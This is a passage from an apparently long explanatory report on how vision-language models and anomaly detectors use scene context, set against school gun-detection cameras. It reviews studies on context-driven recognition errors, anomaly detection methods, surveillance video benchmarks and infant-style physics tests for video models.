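| Shooting range | 1 to 1 | 90% | 99.99% |
| School canteen | 1 to 999 | 0.9% | 91% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector raises an alert for the dim shape at the range but not in the canteen. The canteen's low prior prevents a false alarm if the shape is a bag of chips, but causes a miss if it is a pistol. The prior has both effects because the detector cannot tell the two objects apart in that light. Clearer pictures help in both cases because strong local evidence outweighs the prior.

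In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) hid parts of pictures to test whether recognition systems ignore context or rely on it too much. They edited 1,862 photographs, replacing an expected object with one of similar real size that suited the scene well, moderately or badly. In an office, for example, a large piece of ham replaced a laptop. They then asked six vision-language models to name the object in that part of the picture. The models correctly named about 80 per cent of the original objects but only about 40 per cent of the badly matched ones.

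Much of the drop probably came from the replacements being harder to name, since even those that suited the scene reached only about 50 per cent. The mismatch with the scene accounted for perhaps ten points. The editing does not explain the drop, because newly generated laptops did as well as the original ones.

Covering parts of the picture with visual noise gave a clearer result. When an object did not suit its scene, the models recognized it better as more noise covered the scene. When noise half hid the object, they still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements, apparently because they could guess an original object from its scene, such as a laptop from a desk. Merlo and colleagues repeated part of the work with one model on staged, unedited photographs and also found the effect of a mismatched scene.

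Removing the background does not reliably improve recognition, though. When Vilas and colleagues erased it, one model's accuracy at naming objects rose from 62 to 71 per cent, but the other's fell from 91 to 76 per cent because it had been using the background to help identify objects.

### Does the arithmetic predict what models do?

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested a related version of the account on eleven openly available vision-language models. They used pictures that contradict a common expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The expectation here comes partly from the wording of the question and not only from the scene. They measured it by first asking each model to complete the sentence with no picture, and then fitted

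log-odds of the answer in the picture = a ln τ − b π + c

where τ measures how clear the picture is, π measures how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without a picture, and c is a constant. The weight a was positive in all eleven models and b was reliably positive in ten. The two effects added, with no sign that one depended on the other. For the model LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31, so blurring that cut τ to a tenth would roughly halve the odds of the answer "eagle".

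These effects are real but small compared with the differences between pictures. Clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in the models' answers on new pictures. The equation describes two tendencies but cannot predict whether a model will miss a particular gun.

The team also found that the evidence against the expected answer comes almost entirely from the unexpected object. Blurring the eagle moved the answer towards "parrot", while greying out an equally large area elsewhere barely changed it. In the four models they tested with smaller objects, halving the object's size also moved the answer towards the expected one. Sharpening the object or cropping the picture around it did not help the open models, and cropping usually made them worse.

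Object size matters for school cameras because they film people at a distance. At the 20 pixels per foot used in one district's test of Gun Detect, a seven-inch pistol is about 12 pixels long. Those few pixels give the detector little evidence about the object itself, so it will rely more on whatever it has learned about people, clothing and corridors.

### Missing objects and inventing them

A model that relies too heavily on context can miss objects that don't fit the scene and report expected objects that aren't there. Li and colleagues' ORIC study measures both errors. In one of its examples, the vision-language model GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

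One experiment began with 50 yes-or-no questions from an existing test, half about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. All the objects suited their scenes, and four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100. The researchers then kept the pictures and the correct answers but asked about different objects. For a baseball field with a vehicle in view, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?" For a field that held only a cow, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?" The scores fell to between 58 and 61, compared with about 50 for guessing.

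With 50 questions, each score could easily be off by 14 points, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The researchers attribute it to the mismatch alone because the pictures were the same. But the objects were different, and a vehicle parked beyond a baseball field may appear much smaller than the bat. When they later grouped objects by size, GPT-5 found 94 per cent of the large objects in the ordinary test and 84 per cent of the large unexpected ones. It lost 17 points on medium objects and 10 on small ones. Ten to 17 points is probably a better estimate of the mismatch's effect.

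The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. To find unexpected objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of the larger things in each photograph, but not the photograph itself, and kept the smaller objects it judged unlikely to be there. To find absent objects that a model might wrongly report, they used CLIP to pick ones that would suit a similar picture. The best of 18 vision-language models scored 79.55, and GPT-5 scored 78.61. GPT-5 missed 29 per cent of the objects that were present and reported roughly one in eight of the absent objects as present.

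Two detectors that search for typed-in categories both scored about 72 but tended towards opposite errors. Grounding DINO found 92 per cent of the objects present but also reported 45 per cent of the absent ones. OWLv2 found 63 per cent of the objects present and reported 19 per cent of the absent ones. Both used a threshold of 0.25. A higher threshold would have reduced false reports but missed more objects, and a lower one would have had the reverse effect.

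Li and colleagues then trained the best model on 600 questions of the same type, and its score rose to 82.79. Nearly all of the improvement came from reporting fewer absent objects as present. The share of absent objects it reported fell from 15 to 10 per cent, but the share of unexpected objects it missed fell only from 25 to 24 per cent. Reducing those misses matters more for a gun detector, because the rare event it must not miss is an unexpected object.

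In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (May 2026) found pairs of objects that often appear together in real photographs and erased one of them, leaving, for instance, a skateboard without wheels. The vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 48.0 per cent of questions about the missing object, and Qwen3-VL-32B 64.5 per cent. Some questions were leading, such as one that asked what the wheels were made of and offered "there are no wheels" as the last option. The scores therefore reflect both how well a model recognises what is in the picture and how easily a question misleads it.

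The strongest commercial models do better but still sometimes answer from expectation instead of from the picture. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, collected 4,500 pictures of rare but possible things. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and most of the leading models reported that he wrote 114. The researchers first asked each question without the picture, then counted how often a model kept its first answer after seeing a picture that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 did so in 26 per cent of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30 per cent, and open models in 30 to 72 per cent.

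Ma and colleagues' results look more encouraging than their conclusion that larger models do not solve the problem. Within each family of open models, the rate mostly fell with size, for example from 63 per cent for the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL to 37 per cent for the largest, though it never reached zero. Asking one model to reason step by step raised its rate from 43 to 48 per cent, so a longer explanation may not make a system examine the picture more carefully.

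Vankadaru and DuTell ran part of their test on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Blur and noise still moved all three towards the expected answer. When they cropped the picture to the unexpected object, the models gave the answer that object supported 83 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 51 per cent for a random crop of the same size. The models can evidently recognise most of the unexpected objects without the surrounding scene.

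### People make the same kind of error

People also use scene priors, as Irving Biederman, Robert Mezzanotte and Jan Rabinowitz showed in *Scene Perception* (1982). They named an object, flashed a line drawing of a scene for a fraction of a second, marked a place in it and asked whether the named object had been there. In some drawings the object floated without support, let the background show through, or was the wrong size, in the wrong position or unlikely to appear in that scene. People missed these objects more often than normal ones, and objects with several of these violations were even harder to detect.

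Psychologists have disagreed about why people seem to recognize objects better in scenes where they expect them. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued in 1998 that the advantage came largely from guessing, since someone who has glimpsed a kitchen is more likely to say "yes" when asked about a toaster. When they controlled for this guessing, they found no advantage for expected objects. A similar question arises with ORIC, where a model that wrongly says "yes" when asked about a ball on a baseball field might have misread the pixels or guessed from the grass. The distinction matters little for a security system, because the operator gets the same wrong alert.

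A longer look seems to remove most of the human error. The people who listed the contents of the generated scenes scored only one point lower on objects shown with things they could not appear beside, even though they were free to name whatever they found. Someone with time to examine a picture can collect local evidence until it outweighs the prior. The Oviedo dispatchers seem to have done this, but a reviewer who believes that seconds matter has less chance to. A standard detector runs the same calculation once on each frame, however strange the frame is.

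A model may still register some of the mismatch between an object and its scene. Merlo and colleagues found that one small vision-language model gave more weight to objects that did not suit the scene, even when it named them wrongly. The next section covers systems that flag such a mismatch instead of only naming the object.

### What co-occurrence leaves out

Biederman's floating objects also show that co-occurrence captures little of what people mean by context. A fire hydrant and a mailbox often share a street, so their NPMI is presumably high. It would be just as high if the hydrant stood on top of the mailbox, because the measure records only that both are in the picture. Networks also learn typical positions and sizes, but they learn these, like co-occurrence, because they help predict the labels. The label "hydrant" is correct in either position, and the training penalty is the same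 whether or not the arrangement makes sense.

The labels contain even less information about whether an object is harmless. As with the school officer's holstered pistol, the label "gun" is correct no matter who carries the weapon or why. A setting can lower the score only if guns were less common in similar settings in the training pictures.

This is a particular problem for school gun detectors, because a gun is out of context in a school. Suppose a vendor collects its gun pictures from films, shooting ranges and the internet, and its harmless pictures from school cameras. The detector can then learn to treat lockers and canteen tables as evidence that there is no gun. False alarms in schools would fall and the test results might look excellent, but the detector would be worse at finding guns there. Adding frames from cancelled alerts is otherwise a sensible way to teach look-alikes, but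 it would strengthen this effect unless the vendor also added guns filmed in the same corridors.

The pasting experiments suggest that, as a precaution, a vendor could paste guns into training images of schools as often as phones, clarinets and chip bags, and show some people in camouflage holding harmless objects. The detector would then get less information from the surroundings and have to rely more on the object. It would also lose some useful context, so it might raise more false alarms on dim shapes in places where guns rarely appear.

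None of this would give the detector the Oviedo school's calendar. An engineer could feed the date and a list of events into the software, but a supervised detector would need labelled examples to learn how to use them, including dress-up days on which someone in costume carried a real rifle. Schools can't supply many of those. The engineer could instead write a rule that gives clothing less weight on dress-up days. That would make an alert like the one in Oviedo less likely if the camouflage contributed to it, but a rule that raised the alert threshold for everyone in costume would also help an attacker who wore one that day.

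## Can a system trained on normal scenes flag what does not belong?

A school cannot supply labelled footage of armed students on dress-up day, but its cameras record ordinary days all year. An anomaly detector needs only the ordinary days. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation x for which

p(x) ≤ τ

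where p is the probability density of normal data and τ is a threshold. This is the same as setting a threshold on surprise, −log p(x). The difficulty is in estimating p. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of measurements, and even a small grey frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them. Most methods therefore avoid estimating the whole density.

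### Measuring the distance from normal

One-class methods draw only a boundary around the normal data. A classic version, called support vector data description, looks for the smallest ball that contains nearly all the training points. It chooses a centre c and a radius R to minimise

R² + (1 / (νn)) Σ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²)

where n is the number of training frames and ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks. The R² keeps the ball small, because a ball large enough to hold everything would never raise an alert. The sum adds a penalty for each training frame left outside.

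The choice of ν roughly fixes the false-alarm rate. If m frames lie outside the ball, increasing R² slightly adds that amount to the total but cuts the penalties by m/(νn) times as much, so enlarging the ball lowers the total until m has fallen to about νn. With 10,000 training frames and a ν of 0.001, about ten ordinary frames stay outside. If the new footage resembles the old, roughly one new frame in a thousand will also fall outside. On the earlier guess of 342 million frames a day for Baltimore County, that would be 342,000 flags a day.

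The result also depends on what the distances measure. In raw pixels, a white cat can be closer to a pale dog than to other cats. Deep one-class methods therefore train a network φ to place normal images close to a point c, by minimising the average of ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖². But the network could do this perfectly by mapping every image to c, and then the distances would not separate images with a gun from images without one. One way to prevent this is to keep features that the network learned on another task.

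Reconstruction methods use two networks. An encoder E compresses the image into a short code, a decoder D redraws the image from the code, and the anomaly score is the error:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The code has to be short, or the networks could learn to copy any image. Networks trained on ordinary scenes should redraw unusual ones badly. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017) objected in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* that this isn't guaranteed, because a flexible network may redraw abnormal events just as well.

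They proposed predicting the next frame instead. Their network sees four frames and generates the fifth. In training, it is penalised for errors in brightness, for errors at edges and for motion that differs from the real motion. The team measured the quality of each prediction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / mean squared error)

where M is the largest possible pixel value. A low PSNR means that the frame was hard to predict, and so perhaps abnormal.

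Researchers usually compare such systems by AUROC, the measure used earlier for unfamiliar images. It is given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. On ShanghaiTech, a set of campus surveillance videos, the system built by Liu and colleagues scored 72.8, against 60.9 for an earlier reconstruction network.

The method had two weaknesses for use on a live camera. Liu and colleagues rescaled the PSNR within each test video from 0 for the least predictable frame to 1 for the most predictable, so even a video with nothing unusual in it has a frame with the most suspicious score possible. The PSNR also averages the error over the whole frame, which can hide a small object. Suppose the box from the earlier example, 60 pixels wide, 40 high and 60 brightness levels lighter than the road, moves three pixels when the network predicted it would stay still. Then 240 pixels are wrong by 60 levels,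 which gives a PSNR of about 37 in a 256 by 256 frame. An ordinary pedestrian with 1,000 pixels each wrong by 40 levels would lower the PSNR to about 34 and look more abnormal than the box. Scoring small patches separately would make the box look more abnormal than the pedestrian.

### What kind of anomaly is the moving box?

*Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), distinguishes three kinds of anomaly. One kind, the point anomaly, is unusual by itself, such as a card payment far larger than any the customer has made before.

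A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. If someone usually spends $100 a week on shopping but $1,000 in Christmas week, spending $1,000 in a week in July would be an anomaly. The date is a contextual attribute and the amount is a behavioural one. Detecting such anomalies means using p(x | t), the density of x given the context t, instead of p(x).

A collective anomaly is a group of observations that are unusual together, although each may be normal alone. An example is an electrocardiogram that stays at a low value for too long. The low value occurs in every heartbeat, so only its duration is abnormal.

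The moving box is mainly a collective anomaly, since only the sequence of frames is unusual. It is also contextual, because people and cars move through the same place all day. Suppose that 30 per cent of the objects a camera records are moving, but only one in a thousand boxes is. Measured in base-2 logarithms, the surprise of seeing an object move is about 1.7, but it rises to about 10 if the object is a box. Seeing a person carrying the box would add context and lower the surprise again.

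The methods differ in whether they can use any of this. The table gives what one would expect from their design, not test results.

| Method | Would it flag the moving box? |
|---|---|
| Boundary or reconstruction, one frame at a time | Only if boxes are rare there, and then even if the box is still |
| Prediction of the next frame from several earlier ones | Perhaps when the box starts to move, but less so afterwards |
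| Prediction of several frames from a single one | Probably, if the box moves far enough |
| Surprise at movement, given the type of object | Yes, if a detector labels the box correctly |

The second row needs some explanation. A network that has seen the box move three pixels in each of the last few frames can predict that it will move three more, even if that motion is abnormal. *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes this problem and proposes giving the network a single frame, which contains no earlier motion to continue, and having it predict several later frames. Normal and abnormal events were often hard to tell apart in the next frame, but the differences generally grew in later ones. By the tenth frame, the box in the example would have moved 30 pixels, and 2,400 pixels would be wrong, compared with 240 in the first.

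### The runner on the highway

Mishra, Stricker and Rambach argue in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) that many current image systems cannot detect contextual anomalies even in principle. In their example, a runner is normal on a track but not on a highway.

In their argument, a detector converts an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), called a representation, and then applies some rule ψ to that list. The premise is that the two images have the same representation but different correct answers:

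φ(runner on track) = φ(runner on highway), although the first is normal and the second is not.

The proof takes two lines.

1. The rule ψ receives the same input for both images, so it gives the same answer for both.
2. The correct answers differ, so the detector is wrong about at least one image.

This holds no matter how large or sophisticated the rule is. Mishra and colleagues think the premise describes CLIP, the network from the co-occurrence experiments that matches pictures with text. They reason that its training rewards identifying a picture's subject, so it tends to discard the surroundings.

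The proof is valid, but it requires the two representations to be identical, and those of real photographs are only close. A sufficiently sensitive detector can separate close representations. Suppose that ψ takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation and converts it into a score with the sigmoid. To score the track at 0.10 and the highway at 0.90, their weighted sums must differ by 4.4. If the representations are a distance of 0.5 apart, the weight vector must have a length of at least 8.8, and if they are 0.05 apart, at least 88. Weights that large would also magnify irrelevant differences, such as those in the light or the runner's shirt. Closeness therefore makes the task harder, and probably increases the number of training examples needed, but does not make it impossible.

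The theorem also applies to any φ that loses the relevant difference, not only to representations that mix subject and surroundings. A single list of numbers can preserve that difference, as the pixels themselves do. Even the detector that Mishra and colleagues propose ends by combining its representations into one list and scoring that. CLIP evidently keeps some information about the surroundings, since it did worse in the co-occurrence experiments when objects appeared alongside others they do not usually appear with.

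### Testing it on 1,026 photographs

The proposed detector, CC-CLIP, adds three small sets of trainable layers to CLIP, one each for the subject, the surroundings and the whole scene. In training, a text prompt guides each set towards its role, and a penalty discourages the three from producing similar representations. CC-CLIP then combines the three representations and compares the result with a text representation of "normal" and one of "anomalous".

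Mishra and colleagues trained it on 23,000 generated images in 15 categories, such as a parked car, a sofa or a person running. They tested it on 1,026 real photographs from two free picture sites, and 479 of those photographs showed a subject in the wrong setting.

| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 41.2 |
| AA-CLIP, the best of the earlier CLIP-based anomaly detectors | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, with no training on the task | 73.1 |
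| CC-CLIP | 80.2 |
| CC-CLIP, whole-scene layers only | 60.5 |
| CC-CLIP, trained on normal images only | 70.4 |

An AUROC of 80 means that CC-CLIP ranked a random anomalous photograph above a random normal one four times out of five. CLIP's 41 is further below 50, the score expected from guessing, than chance would explain in a test of this size. If CLIP's representations of normal and anomalous scenes were identical, their scores would tie and the result would be about 50, so the representations must contain some information about the setting, even though CLIP's comparison with the text uses it the wrong way round. The score of 60.5 for the whole-scene layers is further evidence of this. Training improved a single representation of the whole scene, but separating the subject from its surroundings helped much more.

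The result from training only on normal images is the closest to what an anomaly detector would achieve. The headline figure comes from training on both normal and anomalous images, which makes that version of CC-CLIP closer to a supervised detector whose target is a mismatch. CC-CLIP also needs to be told the subject's category. It scored lowest on the person running, at 70.5, although this is the case that motivates the argument, and highest on shopping carts, at 96.2.

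The comparison with vision-language models is weak evidence about current systems. Qwen2-VL has about 2 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and its score fell to 69.5 when the researchers asked how "typical" the scene was instead of how "normal". Another small model, InternVL, rose from 44.5 to 52.2 with the same wording change.

In one error, CC-CLIP flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle. Roof tents are fairly common, but Mishra and colleagues suggest that the training images did not cover them, and that the detector therefore treated an unfamiliar combination as an incompatible one.

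### Finding the object that does not fit

Other researchers try to find the individual object that is out of context. Manoj Acharya and colleagues' Graph Contextual Reasoning Network (2022) represents a scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each relationship between two objects. Roughly, it predicts what an object should be from the objects around it and their relative positions, and a mismatch with the object's appearance suggests that it does not belong. Because the edges include position, such a network could in principle flag the hydrant on top of the mailbox.

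It reached 84.85 per cent accuracy on COCO-OOC, a set of edited photographs with misplaced objects. CC-CLIP reached 97.20 per cent without any training on that set. On the older MIT-OOC set, which Mishra and colleagues count as 42 images, CC-CLIP scored 95.24 per cent, or 40 images correct. They compare this with earlier scores of 73.29 and 90.82 per cent, but neither corresponds to a whole number of images out of 42, so the older methods were presumably tested on a different selection. They also warn that low-level visual cues can often reveal the misplaced objects in both sets.

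Photographs of misplaced objects are rare, so Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, built COinCO, a dataset of 97,722 edited images. For each one, they erased a random object from a photograph in the COCO collection and had an image generator fill the gap with something from a random category. If an object detector could not recognise the new object, the program tried again, up to three attempts in total.

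Three large vision-language models then judged whether each new object was plausible in its location, its size and the objects around it. These criteria are close to the violations Biederman tested on people. Yang and colleagues kept the labels only where all three models agreed, which left 73,929 images, 88 per cent of them out of context. People agreed with the models on 95.1 per cent of a sample of 1,000. This rule probably removed many of the borderline cases, so the sample does little to show how often people would agree with the models on those.

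The team used the labels to train three smaller models, one for each criterion. Average accuracy on new COinCO images rose from 66.2 to 73.7 per cent. They also tested the models on 2,000 unedited COCO photographs, where every object counts as being in context. The models were right 83.2 per cent of the time about size, 91.4 per cent about location and 87.0 per cent about which objects appear together. An object is out of context if it fails any one criterion, so the models would flag at least 16.8 per cent of these ordinary objects, or about 34 per cent if their errors were independent.

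Another of their experiments suggests why this is hard. They trained a model to guess, from the scene alone, which of COCO's 80 categories had been in the erased spot. It was right 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for random guessing, and its top five guesses included the right answer 43 per cent of the time. A scene narrows down what an object might be but usually leaves many possibilities. A system that flagged everything outside its top five guesses would have flagged more than half of the original objects.

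None of these image methods would have noticed the Marines' box, which was plausible in location, size and company.

### Surveillance video and unfamiliar sites

Several public test sets contain surveillance video. UCF-Crime's test set has 290 videos, about half of which contain one of 13 kinds of event, such as assault, burglary or a road accident. XD-Violence covers six kinds of violence, while ShanghaiTech includes milder anomalies, such as skating among pedestrians. Recent work increasingly uses vision-language models not trained on these sets.

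*MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such system. A vision-language model describes one frame per second, or three per second when the picture changes unusually fast. A language model then rates each description from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly anomalous). If a frame scores above 0.5, the system also examines the frames just before it. A separate video model describes short clips, and the system averages the frame and clip ratings.

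It reached an AUROC of 91.9 on XD-Violence and 87.9 on MSAD, a set filmed in 14 kinds of place, better than the trained systems that Dawoud and colleagues list. It scored lower than the best trained system on UCF-Crime (84.3 against 91.1) and on ShanghaiTech (79.0 against 98.1). On UCF-Crime it scored 94.8 for assault but only 59.8 for shoplifting, which involves small movements. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, could process about 40 frames of video per second, so Baltimore County's 9,500 cameras, at 30 frames per second each, would need about 7,000 of these chips.

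Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, ask separately about the setting, the objects and the order of events, then combine the answers. Their system scored 92.9 on UCF-Crime for sorting whole videos into normal and abnormal. That task is easier than finding the abnormal frames, so the score can't be compared with the 84.3.

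The yes-or-no verdicts were less impressive. When any one of the three answers was enough to raise an alert, the system caught 69 per cent of the abnormal UCF-Crime videos and wrongly flagged about one normal video in twenty. On UBnormal, another test set, it raised no false alarms but caught only 30 per cent. It missed some abnormal videos because it sampled too few frames to include the event. In one video of a car park at night, the lights suddenly brightened. Asking about the whole video at once had produced a false alarm, but asking about the setting led to the right answer.

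All of these systems learn what is normal mostly from the internet-scale data used to train their underlying models. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, argue that this often doesn't match what is normal for a particular camera. A fight is normal inside a boxing ring but not in the audience. Location alone may even decide what is abnormal, if people at one site cross the grass in one corner but never in another.

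They tested the argument on Street Scene, a set of videos of a single street where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. Scores are per frame and range from 0 to 1.

| System | Training | UCF-Crime | Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | None | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | None | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | None | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Labelled videos | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal footage of the street | not tested | 0.67 |
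| MLLM-EVAD | Normal footage of the street | not tested | 0.67 |

The three untrained systems did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing. VERA's score of zero overstates how badly it did, because it labelled every frame as normal, and a system that treats all frames alike would more commonly be given 0.5. Still, VERA missed every anomaly even after training on the same ones used in the test.

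Jones helped create Street Scene, and MLLM-EVAD is the team's own system. The team also ran the tests that produced the numbers for the untrained systems. Even so, the gap is large, and the site-trained systems score only 0.67, which means they would rank a random abnormal frame below a random normal one about a third of the time.

Mumcu and colleagues also counted 46 papers on video anomalies from major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and none modelled which activities are normal in which part of the scene. They acknowledge that general models can detect common events such as fights or falls without retraining for each camera. For a school that mostly wants to know about fights, UCF-Crime may be a better guide than a test about parking, though the school would still get alerts from wrestling practice.

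### Unusual is not dangerous

The most basic objection to anomaly detection is that most unusual things are as harmless as the sousaphone. If a school had a perfect anomaly detector and five such things appeared on camera each day, the detector would raise 900 alerts over 180 school days, while the school might go decades without a gun. Improving a supervised detector can reduce its false alarms, but a more accurate model of normal would not remove these alerts, because the objects really are unusual.

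One option is to update the model after each harmless alert, so that a second sousaphone doesn't trigger another. Chandola and colleagues describe this as typical of novelty detection, a closely related field. But a reviewer must judge every new thing correctly, and if they mistake a real pistol for a drama prop, the system learns to ignore pistols. Another option is to add a few labelled examples of real threats to the training data, which Ruff and colleagues report can improve detection significantly. The system then has a partial list of targets, and its advantage on unlisted threats depends on how heavily it relies on that list.

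The objection is much weaker in a factory, where every product is supposed to look the same and almost any departure from normal is worth checking. A scratch or a missing screw is a defect regardless of its cause. A simplified version of CC-CLIP scored 94.2 on a standard set of photographs of manufactured goods, with no training on that set.

### Normal keeps changing

Chandola and colleagues note that normal behaviour often evolves, so a model of it goes out of date. Ruff and colleagues add that normal data can also vary with lighting and between different manufacturers' recording devices. At a school, snow, exams, building work and Christmas costumes all change what is normal, so a model trained in September may well flag ordinary scenes in December.

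The system can update its idea of normal continuously, but this has its own risk. Dawoud and colleagues do so on a very short timescale to decide when to look more closely. Their system measures the motion in the picture, m, and computes

z = (m − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the recent average and standard deviation. Each update keeps 95 per cent of the old value, so at one frame per second the influence of any moment halves in about 14 seconds. To stop a fight from becoming the new normal, the system suspends the updates while z is above 2.3. But motion that increased gradually could stay below 2.3 the whole time and raise the average as it went. The damage would be limited here because the system only uses motion to choose which frames to examine, but a detector that used it to raise alerts would be easy to mislead. Chandola and colleagues warn that malicious people adapt their behaviour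 to look normal.

Alternatively, an engineer can model each context separately, using p(x | t), but each added division leaves less data per context. Dividing a year by season, by weekday or weekend, and by wet or dry weather gives 16 contexts with an average of 23 days each. The Christmas dress-up day would have only one day of footage a year, which is too little to learn how many boys in camouflage are normal.

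### When foreign images look more normal

Models that estimate p(x) directly can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to their training data, so a detector based on surprise would rate the unfamiliar images as more normal. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures. Ruff and colleagues describe the same tendency in normalizing flows, a type of model that can compute p(x) exactly, and report evidence that simple low-level features dominate the result.

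Part of the explanation is that the most probable single image need not resemble a typical one. Suppose a model treats each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 by 32 picture as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of the values in a typical picture add up to about 3,072, so its log probability density is about 1,536 (half that sum) lower than the all-zero picture's. The all-zero picture, a uniform grey, therefore has the highest density, although the model would practically never produce it. Smooth, simple pictures also get higher densities for this reason, and pictures of house numbers tend to be smoother than pictures of animals.

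An engineer can flag pictures with unusually low surprise as well as those with unusually high surprise. This would catch the grey picture, but not a foreign image whose surprise fell in the normal range. Reconstruction may have a similar weakness, since a plain surface, such as the flat side of a cardboard box, is easy to redraw.

### The experience of network security

Computer security specialists tried anomaly detection long before schools did. Chandola and colleagues thought it suited to detecting network intrusions, because records of normal traffic are usually available and labelled attacks are not. They also warned that a false-alarm rate of a few per cent across millions of records can overwhelm an analyst.

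A year later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few operators used machine learning to detect intrusions despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding new ones. Errors also have unusually serious consequences in security, and network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong. They called another problem the semantic gap: an alert shows that some traffic is unusual, but the operator needs to know what it means and whether to act. Much of this also applies to school cameras.

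Banks are an encouraging counterexample, since they have long monitored card payments for anomalies. Chandola and colleagues describe systems that keep a profile of each cardholder and flag purchases that don't match it. But one person's spending is much more regular than what appears in a corridor, and a bank can settle most doubtful cases by asking the customer. A wrong alert may only lead to a text message and some irritation.

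Vision-language models could narrow the semantic gap because they can describe what they flag. In one test video, Kim and colleagues' system identified a fight in a subway station from the sequence of events, including a person running and others helping someone who had fallen. A guard can act on that description far more easily than on a prediction error. But the description still depends on what the model has learned is normal in general, and the results on Street Scene suggest that the guard would often know better what is normal in that particular place.

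## Can a model learn that a box should not move by itself?

What is normal in a corridor or on a street differs from site to site, but some expectations hold everywhere. Objects do not vanish, jump from one place to another or pass through walls. A model might therefore learn these expectations from any large collection of video and apply them to footage from a camera that was not used in training.

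Such knowledge would differ from a record of what usually happens. A school's footage might contain neither a sousaphone nor a box that melts into the floor. Both would then have a frequency of zero, so counting could not show that one is stranger than the other. But a sousaphone stays solid, keeps its shape and goes where its player carries it, which fits how other objects in the footage behave. The melting box breaks a pattern that held for every object the camera recorded. To separate the two, a model has to learn patterns that apply across kinds of object, including kinds missing from its training data.

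A box that slides along the ground with nobody near it conflicts with the expectation that boxes stay where people put them, but it breaks no law of physics. Most research has dealt with the clearer case of physically impossible events.

### A method from infant research

Psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method to study what infants expect of objects before the infants can answer questions. They show an infant two similar events, one of them impossible, and measure how long the infant looks at each. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side, or roll behind it and never reappear. If infants look longer at the disappearance, they presumably expected the ball to go on existing. Infants also look longer at things that are merely new or colourful, so researchers match the two events closely and usually show some ordinary examples first.

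With a video model, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. They show it both videos of a matched pair and compute

S = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

The model gets the pair right if S is positive, so guessing scores 50 per cent. IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos by Ronan Riochet and colleagues, made this a standard test. Alam (2026) notes in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* that its training videos show only possible events. A model trained on them, like an anomaly detector, learns only from normal examples.

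Careful tests use four videos for each scene. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ball rolling down a path. The ball should bounce off a brick in its way and otherwise roll on. The videos show the ball changing course or keeping going, each with and without the brick, so each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model that was simply worse at predicting changes of course would get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50 per cent.

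### Learning by filling in hidden parts

V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, trains on ordinary videos without labels.

1. The program divides a clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them. Usually it hides a large area of the picture for the whole clip.
2. A network called the encoder converts the visible blocks into lists of numbers, called representations.
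3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to estimate the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, which receives the full clip, computes the representations that the predictor should have produced.
5. The algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The penalty is

‖p(f(visible)) − f̄(hidden)‖₁

where f is the encoder, p the predictor and f̄ the slowly changing copy, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The copy's weights are a moving average of the encoder's, which helps to prevent the failure described earlier for one-class anomaly detectors, where every input gets the same representation.

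A model that predicts representations does not have to get every pixel right, unlike the next-frame prediction models described in the previous section. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf, and keep predictable ones, such as the position of a pan. In cooking videos, pans often disappear behind an arm and come back. A predictor that lost track of the pan whenever an arm crossed it would probably incur a large penalty when the pan reappeared.

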